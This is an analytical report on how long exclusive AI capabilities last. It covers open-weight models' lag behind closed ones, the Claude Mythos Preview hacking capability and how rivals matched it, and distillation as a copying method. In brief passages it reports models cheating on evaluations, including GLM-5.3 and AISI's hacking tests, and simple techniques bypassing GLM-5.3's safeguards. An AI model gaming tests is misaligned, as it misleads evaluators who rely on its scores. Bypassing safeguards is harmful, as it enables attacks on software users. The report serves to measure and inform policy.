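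The list also consists mostly of famous cases, and people tend to remember capabilities that two rivals raced to get. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that nobody won a lasting advantage from electricity, which all developed countries now have. Capabilities that a rival matched within weeks are rarely recorded as monopolies, and leaving them out makes the pooled average too long. The list also omits capabilities that no rival bothered to copy, which makes the average too short, and it is hard to know which error is larger.

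Monopolies that are still secret would raise the average if they continue today, but lower it if they ended in less than 6.3 years. For example, adding two unknown cases that each lasted as long as differential cryptanalysis would raise it to 7.6 years. Historians cannot say how many such cases there were.

A constant rate would also be wrong if a lead in AI helps its holder get further ahead, as it did in some of Sytsma's simulations, instead of shrinking over time, as Britain's lead in machinery did. A monopoly would then become less likely to end the longer it lasted, and the longest monopolies would last longer than the formula predicts.

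The biggest doubt is whether monopolies on software last as long as monopolies on hardware. Only two monopolies in the pool, both on cryptographic methods, needed no factories, and they lasted 41 months and at least 16 years. But the academics who ended them did not know that anyone was ahead, while AI companies know a great deal about their rivals' progress. On public benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months in 2026. The pooled rate gives a monopoly about a 5% chance of ending within four months, and the rate from Bostrom's six races gives only 14%. Either AI followers are much faster than Cold War ones, or a benchmark score is much easier to match than a strategic capability.

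## How far behind AI followers are now

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight AI models between under two months and ten months behind the best closed ones, with most between four and eight months. By Epoch AI's measure, the largest gap between American and Chinese models since 2023 was 14 months, a third of the 42-month median length of past strategic monopolies.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag as the time since a leader first scored as high on some test. Raschka did this with an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed.

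The lag grows by a day every day until a better follower appears. Kimi K3, the previous best open-weight model, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July and about 195 days behind by the start of November. Then K3.1 Pro cut the open-weight lag to 64 days. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), many people had begun to doubt Chinese labs during the two quiet months before this release, which was due to cut the gap on a different Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to 3. A measurement of the lag in late October would have been about three times as high as one taken two weeks later.

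The lag up to the follower's release day is the better guide to how long a monopoly lasts, because the monopoly ends when the follower catches up. The lag is 52 days, rather than 64, when measured to 23 October, the day Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro.

The release-day lag also covers only the newest level that the follower has matched. K3.1 Pro also passed the level of the older Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. No open-weight model had matched Fable 5 in the 148 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. One release can therefore end several exclusive periods of different lengths, and the published lag is the shortest.

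Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, was still unmatched on 3 December, 24 days after its release, so forecasters could only estimate how long followers would take to match it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The post also projected from the trends in both countries' scores that a Chinese model would need about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. The second figure is probably longer because American scores were rising faster and Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

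### General ability

Epoch AI's average lag of four months covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better. ECI scores have a margin of error, and Epoch counted the open-weight model as level unless the older closed model scored higher in more than 95% of recalculations. This rule favours the open-weight model. When Epoch required its own score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

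A third estimate of the lag comes from the gap in points, which averaged 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Six or seven months is therefore probably a better estimate from the ECI than four.

For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The increase since then is small. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch changed the statistics behind the index in November 2026, and recalculating might change both averages.

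The forum study that found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks found a lag of four to six months on public ones. It set score thresholds, usually 5% apart, on each of 17 benchmarks and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each threshold, which gave about 110 measurements. This method counts the older levels that a new model passes as well as the newest one, so it should give longer lags than Raschka's even on the same scores.

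The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI's analysts estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put another open-weight Chinese model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

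It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different tests for each. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. In the current era of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to pass GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era, but six months is well over half of 8.5, and three eras are too few to establish a trend. The forum study instead found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

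### The United States and China

Every model to lead the ECI since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four. Open-weight models trailed by an average of three months over much the same period, partly because some of the best early ones were American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. The best open-weight models have since been mostly Chinese, so the two measures now cover nearly the same models.

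The gap narrowed sharply until the start of 2025 and has fluctuated since. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, gives approximate readings from Epoch's chart.

| Date | American lead on the ECI |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 points |
| January 2025 | about 3 points |
| November 2025 | about 9 points |
| Mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5 against Kimi K3) | 5 points |

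The low point in January 2025 came with the release of DeepSeek-R1. At 14 points a year, the 5-point lead in mid-2026 equals a little over four months, close to the shortest lag Epoch has recorded.

### Hacking

Researchers have better measurements of hacking than of any other strategic ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short tasks and on attacking simulated company networks from start to finish. One of these simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. The long-attack result is less certain because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.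 In AISI's tests of models from most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Two other groups got similar figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, was six to seven months behind. Epoch measured this on a cyber version of the ECI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a system). Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

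| Source | Follower | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index, on release day | 2 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | ECI | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Forum study | Best open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Forum study | Best open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, partly non-public | 8 |
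| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General, partly non-public | 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | almost 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Public benchmarks make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Their questions can leak into training data, and developers can also train models on very similar tasks. CAISI's software engineering results show how much this may matter. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a well-known public benchmark, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 79%. On a private benchmark that CAISI built, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Similarly, V4 Pro appeared only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, but CAISI found that it was eight months behind.

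Private benchmarks have their own bias, against open-weight models. To keep their questions secret, testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. The forum study acknowledges that this may exaggerate the gap it reports. Bad hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and checked its setup by reproducing one of the developer's published scores.

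Some tests are also too easy to show any lag. On three sets of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and the best American model scored between 96% and 100%. An index that includes many such tests makes the models look closer than they are.

The lag also depends on the task, even within a single field such as cybersecurity. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares Z.ai's published results for its GLM-5.3 model with those of Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8%. It was much worse at writing exploits, scoring 54% against 78% on one benchmark and completing 130 tasks against 247 on another. These results suggest that using GLM-5.3 instead of Mythos 5 would set back an attacker much more than a company looking for flaws in its own software.

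Kimi K3 had an even wider spread of results. By scaling01's calculation, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights coding and short agent tasks. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far below the leading American models at hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. In the 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28 or 29 for the leading models.

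Long tasks probably widen the lag because a model has to get many steps right in a row. A small difference on short tasks can therefore become a large one in a real operation. For example, a hypothetical follower that completes each step 95% of the time looks almost equal to a leader that does so 99% of the time, but over 32 steps the follower finishes 19% of its attempts and the leader 72%.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. Hacking tests of the released model will therefore make Moonshot look further behind than it is. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai left GLM-5.3's hacking ability intact but at first gave the model only to selected security partners. An American agency that relied on downloadable models to judge Chinese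 hacking ability could therefore think a monopoly still existed after it had ended.

Leaders also hold models back, which makes the lag look shorter. Every estimate in the table compares models that outsiders could test, so it misses any better model that a leading lab keeps in-house. Nobody outside the labs can know which side is withholding more, but American labs probably are, since they have more computing power and have openly withheld some models. The published estimates are therefore more likely to understate the true lag than to overstate it.

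### What the lags mean for a strategic tool

These tests measure only the general model that a bargaining or forecasting tool would run on. A rival with an equally good model might still lack the data, software and trained staff the tool requires.

The longer estimates of the lag, about six to ten months on private tests and long tasks, are probably the best starting point for a bargaining tool. Trade talks last for months and raise problems that public benchmarks rarely include. The two-month estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reasonable low figure for a tool that depends mainly on skills public benchmarks already cover.

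For some jobs, an older level of ability is enough. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber benchmarks, but researchers at Epoch AI still used it to create working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Similarly, if today's open-weight models are already good enough for a useful bargaining tool, no government can monopolize that tool through its model alone.

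The monopoly could last longer than the average lag if the tool needs an ability that only the newest closed model has. AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Past lags come mostly from periods of steadier progress, and a follower may take longer to match a sudden advance than a gradual one.

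## Claude Mythos Preview: how long one restricted AI capability stayed exclusive

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest existing test of a monopoly on a strategic AI capability. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and let only selected defenders use it, because it was unusually good at hacking. By 30 April, British government testers had found that a rival American model performed at about the same level. A Chinese model came close in mid-August, a little over four months after the announcement, and was available for anyone to download about two weeks later.

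### The announcement and the first scores

The Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company's 244-page account of the model was the first it had published for a model it did not put on sale. Anthropic gave access mainly through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models.

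Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, including Glasswing's 12 members. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* puts the number at roughly 50 companies. Axios also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access. Anthropic expected another company to release a model with similar hacking ability in six to 18 months.

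The UK's AISI published its first results within about two weeks of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which included industrial equipment.

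Neither simulation had active defenders or penalised a model for setting off alarms, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting what any of them could do to a well-defended network.

### GPT-5.5 and the stronger version

Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average scores on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap that was within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. The next two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 52.4% and 48.6%. Mythos's 73% from AISI's first evaluation would put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, but still close.

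GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos. Ten attempts are too few for that difference to show that Mythos is better, because two equally good models, each with a 25% chance of finishing an attempt, would get different totals about 79% of the time.

Two weeks later, on 13 May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also finished the second simulation, which no other model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

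Epoch AI explains in a review of 11 June that Glasswing members had used the stronger version since 7 April. AISI's first tests, and therefore the finding that GPT-5.5 was level, were based on an earlier internal version that the defenders were not using.

The stronger version's lead on the 32-step attack could still be partly luck, since two equally good models would differ by three or more completions in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The second simulation and Epoch AI's cyber version of the ECI make luck a less likely explanation. On that index, the stronger Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

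By 23 July the best publicly released closed models had matched the stronger version on the 32-step attack. UK AISI and CAISI reported that four such models had finished it, with the two most capable succeeding in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Some of the four may have been Anthropic's own, so July is only a rough date for when a rival lab caught up. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modest improvement, on 9 June and Mythos 5.2 in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Anthropic may therefore have gained newer exclusive abilities after losing this one.

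### The first open-weight model at that level

The first claims that an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview were premature. In June the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and SecureWorld's *Alert* announced that it had just matched Mythos at finding bugs. The independent test behind the article covered only one type of flaw and compared GLM-5.2, which scored about 39%, with Claude Code, an already publicly available Anthropic coding tool, which scored 32% to 37%. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, half as far as the first version of Mythos Preview.

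Moonshot's Kimi K3 got closer in July. It finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts but reached only step 17 on average, compared with Mythos Preview's 22. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot then released the weights. If finishing the attack once counts as matching Mythos Preview, the closed-model monopoly ended in late July, but Kimi K3's average was much closer to Claude Opus 4.6's than to Mythos Preview's.

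Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai later released them, so the release was probably around 28 August. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) also treats GLM-5.3 as the model that crossed the Mythos threshold.

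The scores are less clear, but GLM-5.3 was probably still behind Mythos Preview, the version that defenders had used since April. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 near Mythos Preview rather than level with it. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits, and Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

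Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind does not settle the question. If the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, it reaches January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. If it is counted back from 16 October, when Epoch AI published the finding, it reaches mid-March to mid-April, the period in which Mythos Preview was announced.

Models may also earn some of their scores by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions in some evaluations. AISI said in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so the problem isn't specific to Chinese models.

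An open-weight model with a working version of the capability therefore probably arrived in late August 2026. Open-weight models may still have been weaker than Mythos Preview at that point, but a weaker rival can end a monopoly.

### How long each holder was alone

| Holder | What ended the exclusive period | End date in 2026 | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, judged by the version AISI tested first | GPT-5.5 | 30 April or earlier | at most 23 |
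| Anthropic, judged by the stronger version | Probably a later closed model from another US lab | Between 11 June and roughly 23 July | 65 to about 107 |
| US labs together | Announcement of GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 129 |
| Holders of closed models | Release of GLM-5.3's weights | About 28 August | about 143 |

The second row starts from 11 June because on that date Epoch AI still judged Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. The upper figure assumes that at least one of the best models in the July tests came from another lab.

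All these periods start with the public announcement. Anthropic was using an early version internally by 24 February, according to its account of the model, and counting from that date would add 42 days to each period. But OpenAI and Z.ai must also have had their models for some time before outsiders could see them, so the two corrections partly cancel out.

Anthropic overestimated its lead by any of these measures when it forecast six to 18 months, much as American analysts did when they predicted that the Soviet Union would not have an atomic bomb until 1953. The American labs' 129 days were about as long as the shortest of the thirteen past monopolies. They were also close to the usual lag of open-weight models at hacking, even though Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

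The 23-day gap is weak evidence of how hard Mythos Preview was to copy. OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.5 from scratch in that time, so it must have started before Anthropic announced its model. As with Sputnik, the follower had nearly finished when the leader succeeded. Z.ai had longer to react, but it too may have done much of the work on GLM-5.3 before April.

Hacking ability was also improving quickly across the field. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend. At that rate, a lead that would have lasted years in a slower field can disappear in months.

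### Whether the lead was overstated

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI thinks the sceptics were right about those benchmarks, but that many of the comparisons used either the earlier version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer and harder tests showed a large gap between the two models.

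Epoch AI also separates writing exploits from finding flaws. The evidence for a large jump is strong for writing exploits but weak for finding flaws, which earlier models already did very well. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program, so this does not show that the small models matched Mythos. But Anthropic may never have had a monopoly on finding flaws.

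The security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. In its chart, reproduced by The Decoder, the odds of detecting a flaw were about 11 to 1 for Mythos (roughly 92%) and 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5 (roughly 88%). XBOW also found that GPT-5.5, when given more time, often matched or beat Mythos at a lower cost. A rival with a slightly weaker model can therefore make up some of the difference by running it for longer, which shortens the time a monopoly is useful.

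### What defenders did with the time

Defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for Glasswing, said members sometimes found twice as many serious flaws in a few weeks as they normally would in a year. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* reports that the model also found weaknesses in classified government networks, though it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately.

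The number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded for 21 large organisations also rose, to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. Palo Alto Networks said that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

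It is hard to know how much of this required Mythos. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI ran its own programme, so defenders were suddenly spending far more on looking for flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Well-funded searches with older models might have found much of the total in other software too. Mythos probably helped most by making it quicker to tell real and serious flaws from harmless ones.

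The defenders' head start continued after GPT-5.5 went on sale because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and gave a less restricted one only to approved defenders. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards anyway. The head start over attackers was therefore about 143 days, six times as long as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on the first measure.

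In the meantime, a hacker with modest skills used two older closed models to break into at least 14 companies, according to Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The models' safeguards flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren concluded in June that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5, because efforts to keep such models from criminals would eventually fail.

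Finding a flaw protects users only after the developer fixes it and they install the fix, and about five months was not long enough for that to happen everywhere. In October, about eight weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, developers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that releasing Mythos's weights in April would have been more or less fine. By 30 October he largely stood by that view but was nervous about it. He thinks more people and money were going into fixing software, and much of the surge may have been defenders' own discoveries. The disclosures show that many serious flaws were still unfixed when the head start ended, but they therefore do not prove that attackers were using GLM-5.3.

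## How followers copy a leading model: distillation, theft and staff moves

A follower can copy a leading AI model by training its own model on the leading model's answers (distillation), by stealing the leader's weights or designs, or by hiring people who worked on it. Stolen weights would end a monopoly fastest, but the best-known leaks were of models that were not the most advanced of their time. Distillation is much better documented. It probably cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, but it works only if the follower can query the leading model.

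### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from answers supplied by a teacher model. A developer starts with a large set of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as fixing software bugs. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and usually throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

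The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, uses the teacher's probabilities. At each position *t* in an answer, the teacher gives every possible token *v* a probability *p*ₜ(*v*), and the student gives it a probability *q*ₜ(*v*). Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss

*L* = −Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) ln *q*ₜ(*v*),

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

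Outsiders can't do this with most closed models, because the developers don't reveal the full probabilities, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* They have to work from the text alone, with the simpler loss

*L* = −Σₜ ln *q*ₜ(*y*ₜ),

where *y*ₜ is the token the teacher actually wrote.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The first formula gives a loss of 0.89 at that position. The second gives 0.69, 1.20 or 1.61, depending on which token the teacher wrote, but it also averages 0.89 over many answers. Training on text therefore gives the student the same signal with more noise, and a follower can compensate by collecting more answers.

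*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compared the two methods on a test of graduate-level science. With one set of training prompts, both raised the students' average score from about 26% to 31%. With another, text alone did slightly better, at 29% against 28%. Guessing would score 25% on this test, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well either method transfers advanced ability.

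### From copied style to copied ability

In 2023, distillation mostly copied the way a model wrote. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) trained open models on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations that people had had with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the trained models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. They had copied ChatGPT's confident tone, which hid their mistakes from people who didn't know the subject.

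Copying a narrow skill worked much better. Training a student model on about 6,000 questions and answers on facts from Wikipedia brought it close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. For general ability, starting from a stronger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

The results were much better by January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares one of these students with a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives their average scores as 71.55 for the student and 58.45 for the other model. The French lab Mistral ran a similar comparison and found a much smaller advantage for the student, 60.71 against 58.91.

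The models distilled from R1 probably did better than the distilled models of 2023 because they started from stronger base models and were trained on the reasoning as well as the answers. They also had more data. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition maths (AIME) | Maths (MATH) | Science (GPQA) |
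|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model kept most of R1's score on the easier maths test, but lost more than half of it on the science test and nearly two-thirds on competition maths. A follower that tested its copy only on easy problems would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had copied.

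DeepSeek could use all of R1's reasoning because it owned the model. Leading American labs now hide their models' full reasoning and show customers at most a summary, but summaries still help a follower. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the outputs of GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and its score on school maths problems rose from under 1% to over 50%. The leading models had mastered such problems long before, so this is evidence only about basic skills.

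### What distillation saves, and how well defences work

Followers need a shortcut because they have much less compute. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and that the saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. It calls its evidence patchy.

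The time a follower gains from that saving depends on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of ability is falling anyway. If it falls by a factor of three to six each year, a threefold saving is equivalent to seven to twelve months of waiting. That estimate is probably too high for most followers, because they also need time for experiments and can get training data in other ways.

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial for Chinese labs or that its effect on their lag is easy to measure. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so a teacher model's answers cannot replace that stage. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, similarly describes a teacher's output as an efficient way to start a model reasoning, but not the main cause of Chinese progress.

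Developers have had little success in making their models' answers less useful for training other models. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of such defences on three benchmarks, and only one of the 27 combinations clearly worked. Removing the written reasoning cut the student model's score on a maths test to 46% of what it would otherwise have been. In the other 26 combinations, the student kept at least 93% of its score.

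*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports more success from rewriting the teacher's reasoning before releasing it, which weakened even fairly capable students. But Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can make the reasoning considerably worse, and paying customers would see the same text. They also found that students that adapted to a defence scored about 50% higher than those that did not. These defences may therefore make copying slower and more expensive, but a follower can still learn from any answers it gets.

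### What American labs and agencies alleged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it accused Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, about 640,000 a day. SCSP's October report compiles these figures.

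| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills Anthropic thinks it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, using software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, using computers, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

SCSP gives a total of at least 44.8 million and treats these numbers as one company's allegations that nobody has independently checked. Anthropic competes with all four firms, but it watched MiniMax's campaign while the new MiniMax model was still in training. Anthropic reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If so, a follower can begin copying a newly released model within a day.

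The number of exchanges doesn't reliably show how much each company gained. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, and that this could have noticeably improved their models. But using one model's answers to improve another is a research problem, and the wrong data can make the second model worse. Moonshot had about a quarter as many recorded exchanges as MiniMax, yet it went on to release the best open-weight model of 2026.

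Training a competing model on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms of use. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all treated the practice as a breach of contract. The US government soon took a stronger position. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about the practice on 23 April. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, to build Kimi K3.

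Fable 5 came out on 9 June, about six weeks before that accusation, and K3 was already public when the accusation was made. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5's answers only late in K3's training. Those answers may have improved K3's performance, but they can't account for the base model, which takes weeks or months to train. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the claim and pointed to K3's technical innovations.

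The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), all US agencies, made the broadest accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September. It listed six firms, the four Anthropic had named plus StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described distillation as the core of these firms' strategy and "not merely a supplement", and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

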